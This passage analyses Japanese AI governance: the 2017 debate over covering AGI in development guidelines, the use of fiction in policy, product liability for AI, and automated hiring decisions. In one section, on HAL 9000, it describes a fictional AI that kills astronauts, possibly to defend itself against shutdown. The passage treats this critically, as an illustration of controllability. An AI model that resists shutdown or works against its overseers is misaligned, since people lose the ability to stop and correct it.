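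In that opinion, Preferred Networks distinguished three things that people call AI: AGI, information systems in general, and systems built with statistical machine learning. Each has its own risks, and a principle meant for one may do harm when applied to another. The company considered AGI a hypothesis with no technical path in sight. It cited a story by another of the communications ministry's teams, set in the 2030s, in which a humanlike AI robot lives with a family. Because such stories are easy to discuss, they may draw attention away from risks that society actually faces.

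The company also thought the Development Guidelines defined AI too broadly. Software that converts typed Japanese syllables into characters reorders its suggestions based on the user's past choices, so it too changes its output by learning. A company could reasonably ask whether its text-entry software had to follow the guidelines' nine principles.

Maruyama later made the point about distraction more fully in *人工知能研究者として私たちがすべきこと*. He argued that excessive hopes and fears both make it harder to see the real threats, such as the loss of privacy through facial recognition, fake news that undermines democracy, and worse working conditions at companies that use software to optimize labour. He asked researchers to help people be afraid of the right things. His argument is hard to dismiss as self-interest, since he wanted more attention to the harms of products already on the market.

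Keidanren's objection was more commercial. In a mission statement that Hirano quotes, its task force on AI principles complained that existing principles dwelt on risk and that some warnings assumed technology nobody had any prospect of building. It cited Japan's guidelines on human embryonic stem cells as rules that had delayed research in the country. Hiroaki Kitano, who led the task force and was the council's vice-chair, compared Japan to a football team losing 5–0 away from home, according to the Cabinet Office. He argued that if Japanese companies ended up depending on American or Chinese platforms, they would have to follow the platform owners' rules whatever principles Japan had written.

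Ohya answered the general worry about regulation at the same meeting. He warned that when something goes wrong in an unregulated field, a frightened public may demand strict rules at once, and that loosening them afterwards takes great effort, citing the rules on drones as an example. By this reasoning, a light rule made early can protect an industry.

In his 2021 slides, Hirano attributes the view that AGI should be exempt from soft law to Preferred Networks and to Keidanren's AI strategy of February 2019. But neither Preferred Networks' opinion nor the Keidanren statement, as Hirano quotes it, requests an exemption. In its slides for the 2018 meeting, Keidanren asked for risks to be accurately recognized and controlled, and its summary of the 2019 strategy lists a limited ability to deal with unknown events among the features of current AI. Both are consistent with a belief that AGI was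 remote, but that belief does not imply a demand for an exemption.

Hirano also shortened Preferred Networks' opinion, using an ellipsis to omit the company's concession that discussions which assume AGI have "a certain meaning". He kept its call for discussion based on more concrete, individual scenarios, which is close to what he wanted himself.

### Hirano's case for using fiction

Hirano argues that to protect people from a danger, somebody has to foresee it in some detail, since otherwise nobody can think of a countermeasure or justify paying for one. People find it hard to take abstract dangers seriously, but they understand and remember stories, so he thinks stories about AI help people see what to guard against. He adds that the method is common. American law professors teach with invented cases, which students call "hypos", and philosophers use thought experiments. Privacy scholars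 routinely mention Big Brother, and writers on robot ethics cite Asimov's laws.

The first step is sound for particular safeguards, because an engineer who wants to prevent a specific failure needs some idea of how it might happen. But it is hard to reconcile with the Conference's main reason for covering AGI, which was that nobody could predict what AGI would do. Hirano quotes a similar argument that people cannot understand AGI until they have built it, so waiting for understanding means improvising the safety measures at the last minute. If that is right, stories written beforehand will not supply the understanding either. Uncertainty can justify broad principles such as human supervision without fiction, and the Conference had not relied on fiction to reach its decision.

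There is good evidence that stories persuade people, but they can also persuade people of false things. Hirano mentions the killing of George Floyd in 2020, which moved people far more than the abstract statement that discrimination exists. But the killing was a real event, and so was evidence of police violence as well as a story about it, whereas a film about a murderous computer is no evidence that such computers are likely.

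The comparison with law teaching has a similar limit, because a professor who invents a case does not claim that its facts will occur. Students take the facts as given and work out which rule applies. This is good training, and it can expose a gap in a rule before a real case does. Fiction can likewise show drafters whether a principle gives a sensible answer in an odd situation, but they need other evidence to decide how much money or research time to spend on that situation.

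Hirano saw some of this danger and proposed a limit based on Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence. Under that rule, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, among other things, substantially outweighs its value as proof. Hirano would permit a story only if its value as proof exceeds the prejudice it creates. This is stricter than the American rule because it excludes a story whose value and prejudice are about equal, whereas a US judge would admit such evidence.

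### RoboCop and HAL as lessons in controllability

Hirano teaches a second-year course on AI and robot law, and he doubts that students learn much from hearing that AI may lack controllability. They may memorize the phrase for the exam without seeing why anyone should spend money on the problem. So he refers them to the opening of *RoboCop* (1987), in which a manufacturer demonstrates a prototype security robot to its board and the robot malfunctions, shooting a young executive dead.

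In the film, the executive points a gun at the robot as part of the demonstration. The robot orders him to drop it and starts a countdown. He drops it, but the robot fails to register that he is unarmed and carries on counting while the technicians try and fail to stop it. A working emergency stop would have saved him despite the fault in perception. That is a good reason for the guidelines' comments on controllability to mention shutdown as well as supervision, since the control has to work even when other parts of the system fail.

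The scene passes Hirano's test fairly easily on this point. Its lesson depends on the order of events, which viewers can check for themselves, and would be the same if the robot were a factory press. But the robot is a specialized machine with a fault, so the scene supports a rule about emergency stops and is of almost no use in deciding whether guidelines should cover AGI.

HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is more relevant to AGI. HAL runs the ship, converses, and kills astronauts. Hirano lists three explanations people have offered for the killings: HAL was removing an obstacle to the mission, defending itself, or caught between contradictory orders. Each explanation calls for different precautions. If the cause was contradictory orders, the designers should have checked the instructions for conflicts. If HAL was defending itself, an off switch alone would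 not have been enough, because the crew's plan to use it would have given HAL a reason to attack first.

This distinction is useful, and a drafter could not learn it from the *RoboCop* scene. Controllability requires both a means of stopping the system and a system that does not work against the people trying to stop it. Still, a drafter cannot learn from *2001* which of the three failures is most likely, because the film-makers invented HAL and left its motives open. HAL is also a more prejudicial example than the security robot, because viewers remember a calm voice and a murder and may come to picture the danger of AI as a hostile character. Someone drafting rules for a credit-scoring system would do better to disregard HAL. Under Hirano's own test, HAL seems admissible as an illustration of how a shutdown control might fail, but not as a reason to expect that AGI will kill people.

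### Scientists and public safety

Hirano opens the article with a passage from *Catastrophe* (2004) by Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar. Posner argued that scientists put advancing knowledge ahead of protecting society from science, while policymakers have the opposite priority. Hirano concludes that society should not leave the limits of AI to those who build it. He also says he was the first of the drafters to propose the passage in the Cabinet Office's principles saying that AI developers should have a grounding in the social sciences and ethics, which for him included a willingness to learn from fiction.

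This is a reasonable general argument for outside oversight. Posner did not accuse scientists of indifference to safety, and a longer quotation in Hirano's slides includes his remark that safety is simply "not their business". But the argument does not fit the 2017 dispute well. Hori and Nakagawa were AI researchers, and both wanted the guidelines to cover AGI. So did Takeda, who told the joint meeting that he was speaking as an AI researcher. The main opposition came from a company, which better fits Hirano's other explanation, that businesses dislike warnings that might hurt their profits.

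Neither explanation shows that the objectors were wrong. Hirano discounts an optimistic remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, partly because Hassabis works for a large company that develops AI. He then cites Elon Musk among the famous people who have warned of AI's dangers, although Musk also runs companies. He also does not answer Keidanren's stem-cell example, the only evidence from either side about what research rules had done in Japan. He could have replied that the AI guidelines did not require anyone to get approval for a project. That would have distinguished the guidelines from a permit system, but it would not have shown that cautious companies would ignore the guidelines.

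### AGI as a hypothesis

The 2017 report itself noted a forecast that AGI resembling human intelligence would arrive within ten to twenty years, through research modelled on the whole brain. AI has developed by a different route, but the claim that no technical path was in sight looks weak in hindsight. Preferred Networks had described AGI as AI that can solve unknown problems flexibly and creatively. General-purpose models in use in 2026 do this across many kinds of work, though people still disagree about whether to call them AGI.

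IBM Japan's proposal to wait until AGI was clearly in prospect would therefore no longer justify leaving AGI out of the guidelines. Nakagawa's doubt about separating general from specialized AI also matters more now, because one model may draft a contract, write software and control a robot. If the guidelines had exempted AGI, developers could have argued at length about whether their systems counted as AGI. The March 2026 edition of the merged guidelines includes a duty to keep models in line with human intentions, which already applies to systems in use.

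Ohya has since turned to questions that come after the one he debated in 2017. In *AGI と社会と人類と*, an essay for the communications ministry's journal, he asks whether the law should recognize an AGI as a person, and whether one could even count individuals among networked AGIs. He also worries about education, because people often learn by repeating simple tasks before they attempt hard ones, and they may lose that chance if AGI takes over the simple tasks.

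Preferred Networks' warning about distraction did not depend on its forecast, so the forecast's failure does not refute the warning. Facial recognition and fake news can do harm whether or not the software behind them has general intelligence, and a committee that spends its meetings on artificial general intelligence has less time to discuss them.

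## Applying the principles to product defects and automated decisions

The Development Guidelines recommend that developers test their systems in advance and keep them controllable, but do not specify who pays if a system injures someone. Kozuka noted that a lawyer could still see possible liability in the principles of controllability, safety and user assistance if a developer skipped the recommended checks. He added that the guidelines' emphasis on explanation could imply that users bear the risk of whatever happens.

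In *AIネットワークと製造物責任* (2018), an article for the journal of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Hirano went through the principles in turn and considered which product liability problems each one brought to mind. The opinions were his own, not the Conference's.

### Design defects and the controllability principle

Under ordinary Japanese tort law, an injured person has to prove that someone was negligent. The Product Liability Act replaces negligence with a defect, which the Act defines as a lack of the safety that a product should normally have. Courts and scholars distinguish three kinds:

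- **Manufacturing defect:** the maker did not build the unit according to its own design.
- **Design defect:** the design itself is unsafe, so every unit has the same fault.
- **Warning defect:** the product has a danger that the maker cannot remove, and the maker did not tell users enough about it.

Hirano concentrates on design defects, which have been central to the development of product liability law. The concept also suits AI because copies of a program are identical, so a fault in one is usually present in all of them.

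Japan's Product Liability Act covers only movable physical things, so it applies to a car or robot containing AI but not to AI on its own. Hirano defended this limit. Product liability arose to deal with the faulty units that mass production inevitably turns out, and he thought extending the existing Act to software would contradict its purpose. The European Union has since revised its product liability directive to include software.

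The controllability principle led Hirano to consider the "kill switch", which stops a machine that has gone out of control. If a robot without one injures a bystander, the victim can argue that the design was defective. American courts generally decide such claims by comparing the product with a reasonable alternative design, and Hirano says Japanese courts have used the same comparison. The victim must prove that a safer design was available and that it was unreasonable not to adopt it. The second requirement exists because, after an accident, almost anyone can think of a device that would have prevented it.

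In an invented example, a company sells a warehouse robot without a manual override, which would have cost 2,000 yen per unit. Over its working life, each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury that costs 50 million yen, so the expected loss is 5,000 yen. The override would cut the chance to 1 in 50,000 and the expected loss to 1,000 yen. Because the override would reduce the expected loss by 4,000 yen and cost only 2,000 yen, leaving it out suggests a design defect.

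But suppose the override sometimes stops the robot in front of a forklift, which adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of an equally costly injury. This new danger has an expected cost of 2,500 yen, so the net saving falls to 1,500 yen. The company's choice then looks reasonable, because the override costs more than it saves.

Courts also consider things that are harder to price. Hirano's February 2018 slides on robots, on the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications website, list the factors in the Restatement, an influential American summary of the law. These factors include maintenance, appearance, the range of products on sale and what consumers expect.

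Japan's statute does not mention alternative designs. When parliament debated it in 1994, a government official explained that the standard was the safety an ordinary person would expect, without favoring the maker or the victim. Hirano considers the definition vague, and it allows public attitudes to AI to influence a verdict. He cites a 2012 Osaka High Court decision about konjac jelly, a firm sweet that can choke people, in which the court took account of how dangerous the public thought the sweet was.

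The guidelines' comments on controllability mention shutting a system down, so a victim could cite them to show that the industry knew of this alternative in 2017. The guidelines could therefore affect the outcome of a lawsuit even though they carry no penalties. Hirano does not argue, however, that departing from them is itself a defect.

### How much safety the law demands

Under the safety principle, developers should take measures as far as possible given the technology. Hirano took this as consistent with product liability law, which does not hold manufacturers liable for every accident. He gave the example of a customer who spills takeaway coffee and is seriously burned. The seller could prevent such burns only by serving everyone lukewarm coffee. Hirano would therefore leave the loss with the customer, who can avoid it more easily by being careful.

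The reasoning is sound for coffee, which everyone knows is hot, but it favours manufacturers much less when the product contains AI. A pedestrian can do little about a driverless car that fails to detect people, and its owner may have no way of knowing about the fault. Hirano also argues that a manufacturer cannot simply sell the car with a warning. Under both Japanese and American law, he writes, it must first improve the design as far as it can and may use warnings only for the danger that remains.

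Manufacturers also can't rely much on the novelty of AI. The Act excuses a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at delivery. In a 2005 case about food poisoning from a fish dish, the Tokyo High Court held that this defence depends on whether anyone could have recognised the defect, not on whether anyone could have removed the danger. AI's tendency to behave unpredictably is well known, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered it.

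### Accidents that nobody can explain

The transparency principle concerns proof, because a victim may be unable to identify a defect if nobody can reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did. American courts sometimes address this problem with the malfunction doctrine. If the victim shows that such accidents normally result from a defect and offers evidence against other causes, the court may infer a defect without knowing what it was. Hirano found several similar decisions in Japan.

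His main example is a California trial court's 2013 ruling in litigation against Toyota. A Camry had accelerated into a building, and the plaintiff blamed its software. Toyota replied that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The expert evidence did not settle the matter, and Toyota asked the court to rule in its favour without a jury. The court refused, partly because the car's software kept no record of its own failures, so the absence of a known fault did not prove whether one had occurred.

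Hirano inferred from the ruling that manufacturers using AI might effectively have to show that the AI did not cause an accident. The ruling itself only let the case go to a jury, and he acknowledged that other courts might not follow it. Still, it gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep logs, while the guidelines could only recommend doing so. The logs could clear the manufacturer or prove the victim's case.

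### The manufacturer's claim against the AI supplier

Opacity causes a further problem when one company makes the product and another supplies the AI. Suppose that a driverless car injures a pedestrian, a court infers a defect, and the carmaker pays. The carmaker should be able to recover the money from the supplier if it can show that the defect was in the AI. The court's inference is of little use for this, because it establishes only that something in the car was defective.

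The networks that the principle of collaboration is meant to encourage make a fault harder to locate. If a car exchanges data with roadside equipment, the fault may lie in the car's AI, the rest of the car, the equipment's AI or the rest of the equipment.

Hirano objected to this on grounds of fairness and economics. A carmaker that cannot recover its money pays for another company's mistake, and its reputation suffers. The supplier has less reason to make its AI safer, and the price of the AI does not reflect the harm it does. Some manufacturers might give up useful products. Hirano compared manufacturers in this position to civilians hit by a strike that its planners knew would miss its target. He made an exception for products that the two companies had designed together, where it may be fair for the manufacturer to pay.

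He found the same concern in a 2017 paper by Morita, a law professor at Tohoku University, who added that courts would have trouble deciding each company's share of the blame. Contracts could solve part of the problem, since a carmaker can insist on access to logs and agree in advance how to divide the cost of unexplained accidents. Hirano advised manufacturers to press their suppliers for more transparent and controllable AI. Kozuka later argued, also in the journal of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, that companies should carry out AI principles through contracts along the whole supply chain. But a small manufacturer that depends on a large AI company may not get such terms.

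### The economy ministry's guidance of 2026

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) addressed liability directly in its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (April 2026), which sets out a study group's views on how existing law would apply to hypothetical cases. The guidance creates no new rules, and courts may disagree with it. Like Hirano, METI reads the Product Liability Act as covering machines that contain AI but not AI alone.

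METI mainly distinguishes AI that assists human judgment from AI that people are meant to rely on instead of judging for themselves. If the AI only assists, the liability of the business using it depends on whether the business took proper care in its final decision. The developer will seldom be liable to outsiders, but may be if it failed to explain the system's limits or guard against an obvious risk. METI cites a 2018 case in which a driver followed a navigation system down a narrow, overgrown road and sued the system's makers over the scratches. The court held that the driver should have judged the road independently. When AI replaces human judgment, there may be no human decision to assess, and METI expects negligence to be harder to determine.

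The guidance also lends some support to Kozuka's guess that the government wanted to offer developers a safe harbour. According to METI, whether a company followed the AI Guidelines for Business does not determine whether it was negligent. But a company that had analysed its risks in line with them could more easily argue that it could not have foreseen an unusual risk. This helps less in a product liability claim, where the victim does not have to prove negligence.

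The guidance is not well suited to the dispute between manufacturer and supplier. METI focused on injuries to outsiders and set aside most contractual questions. Its study group did not discuss cases where the developer, the provider and the business user are three separate companies, although Hirano's problem is likely to be worst in long supply chains.

### Dismissed teachers and false findings of fraud

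Product liability law covers only harm to life, body or property, so it doesn't help someone who loses a job because of a bad score. By 2025 Hirano was paying more attention to such decisions. He belonged to the Cabinet Office study group whose work preceded the AI Promotion Act, and on 16 March 2025, before the Act was passed, he gave a talk about the bill. In *AI法案とAI制度研究会*, Hirano (2025) raised concerns about inappropriate uses of AI, above all automated decisions about people, and about excessive reliance on AI.

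He illustrated the first with two American cases. The Houston school district rated teachers with an algorithm called EVAAS and dismissed the lowest scorers or did not renew their contracts. SAS, which supplied the algorithm, treated its source code and statistical methods as trade secrets and disclosed them to neither the teachers nor the district, so the teachers could not reproduce their scores or find mistakes in them. In 2017 a federal court indicated that this could violate their constitutional right to a fair procedure. The parties settled that October, so Hirano overstated the case's authority when he wrote in his slides that the practice was held unconstitutional.

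The second case concerned MiDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to decide automatically whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Hirano reports that 93% of its findings were wrong. People falsely accused of fraud sued the officials who ran the system, and in 2019 an appeals court allowed their claim to proceed without deciding whether the officials were liable.

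The main complaint in Houston was secrecy, which would have been a problem even if the scores were accurate, while in Michigan it was error on a large scale. Hirano thought both cases were relevant to Japan because its national and local governments were planning to use more AI. The comparison is weaker for private employers, since both lawsuits relied on constitutional limits on public bodies.

### The AI Promotion Act and the guidelines of December 2025

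Hirano looked for an answer in two articles of the bill. Article 13 requires the state to draw up guidelines that follow the intent of international norms, and to take other measures to ensure that people develop and use AI properly. Article 16 requires the state to analyse cases in which improper purposes or inappropriate methods have led to violations of people's rights, and to work out countermeasures. On that basis, the state is to give guidance, advice and information to businesses and others, and take "other necessary measures".

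Hirano regarded opaque or inaccurate automated decisions as an inappropriate use of AI. On this reading, Article 16 would have the state investigate a case in Japan like those in Houston or Michigan. Article 13 would make the OECD's principles, including transparency, a standard for judging what went wrong.

The wording allows this but does not require it. The bill's statement of principles gives crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples of harm, and covers dismissals and benefits only implicitly, through a general reference to people's rights and interests. Both articles also impose duties on the state, and neither gives a dismissed teacher the right to see a score or have it corrected.

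Parliament passed the Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The government published the guidelines on 19 December. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), the guidelines impose no penalties and do not define what counts as appropriate. They encourage companies to manage risks throughout a system's life and to explain its outputs and the sources of its training data. Companies should also give users the information they need to use AI properly, which may include warnings against misuse that leads to unfair discrimination, for instance in employment. This last point comes closest to Hirano's concern. Clifford Chance adds that companies still have a reason to comply, because nobody knows how far the state's power to take "other necessary measures" extends.

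In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, Yoshinaga (2025) is more confident that voluntary rules work in Japan. She argues that companies there follow official guidelines to protect their reputations and avoid stricter regulation. Her argument is plausible for public failures such as car crashes but less convincing for automated hiring, because rejected applicants may never learn that an algorithm assessed them. Yoshinaga also suggests reviving the 2017 controllability principle as AI systems become more autonomous.

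### Who should have to prove that the AI is better

Hirano had already written at length about his second concern, over-reliance. *Algorithm Aversion or Automation Bias in AI Hiring* (Hirano, 2024) opens with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computer reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve many more, and ground radar showed nothing. He correctly reported the warning as a false alarm.

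Most people in such a position are more inclined to accept the machine's output, a tendency called automation bias, which can turn human supervision into a formality. The full text, in the journal of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, recommends training and a requirement that officials give their own reasons instead of just citing the AI. The problem also affects METI's approach to AI that assists human judgment. If people usually approve whatever the system proposes, the law will be assessing a decision that people hardly made.

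Some researchers worry about the opposite mistake. In 2014 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even when it predicts better than a human. Hirano accepted that this happens, but replied that the argument for using the algorithm assumes it is more accurate, and that those who want to replace human judgment should have to prove it.

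He thought they had not done so in hiring. Predictions about individual employees have large errors, and many tools find correlations without showing that one thing causes another. One notorious tool treated being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as signs of a good employee. He proposed regular audits, some by independent auditors, with published results. He also said companies should explain their systems plainly and let outside researchers check their accuracy claims.

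Critics answer that human recruiters are biased and opaque too. Hirano compares this argument to crossing on a red light because everyone else does, and says that both humans and machines should improve. He mentions orchestras that hired more women after introducing blind auditions. This is a fair reply to anyone excusing biased software, but it doesn't settle what an employer should do in the meantime. If the choice is between a biased recruiter and a somewhat less biased program, putting the burden of proof only on the program keeps the recruiter in place, although nobody has tested the recruiter's accuracy either. Hirano's best answer is that employers and suppliers, not applicants, hold the information needed to test the program.

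He also thinks that some decisions do not suit AI, however accurate it is. A machine can apply a speed limit, but a duty to drive at a reasonable speed requires judgment about the circumstances. In the 2025 talk he gave the example of a baseball umpire's decision after Shohei Ohtani became the first player to hit 50 home runs and steal 50 bases in a season. The pitcher took longer than the permitted 15 seconds to throw to the next batter, and the umpire did not call a violation. Software that rejects everyone who has been out of regular work for six months makes no such exception for an applicant who was nursing a parent.

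His remaining objection is ethical. He argues that respect for human dignity requires an employer to consider each applicant as an individual. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate program, but also to a recruiter who spends ten seconds on each application.
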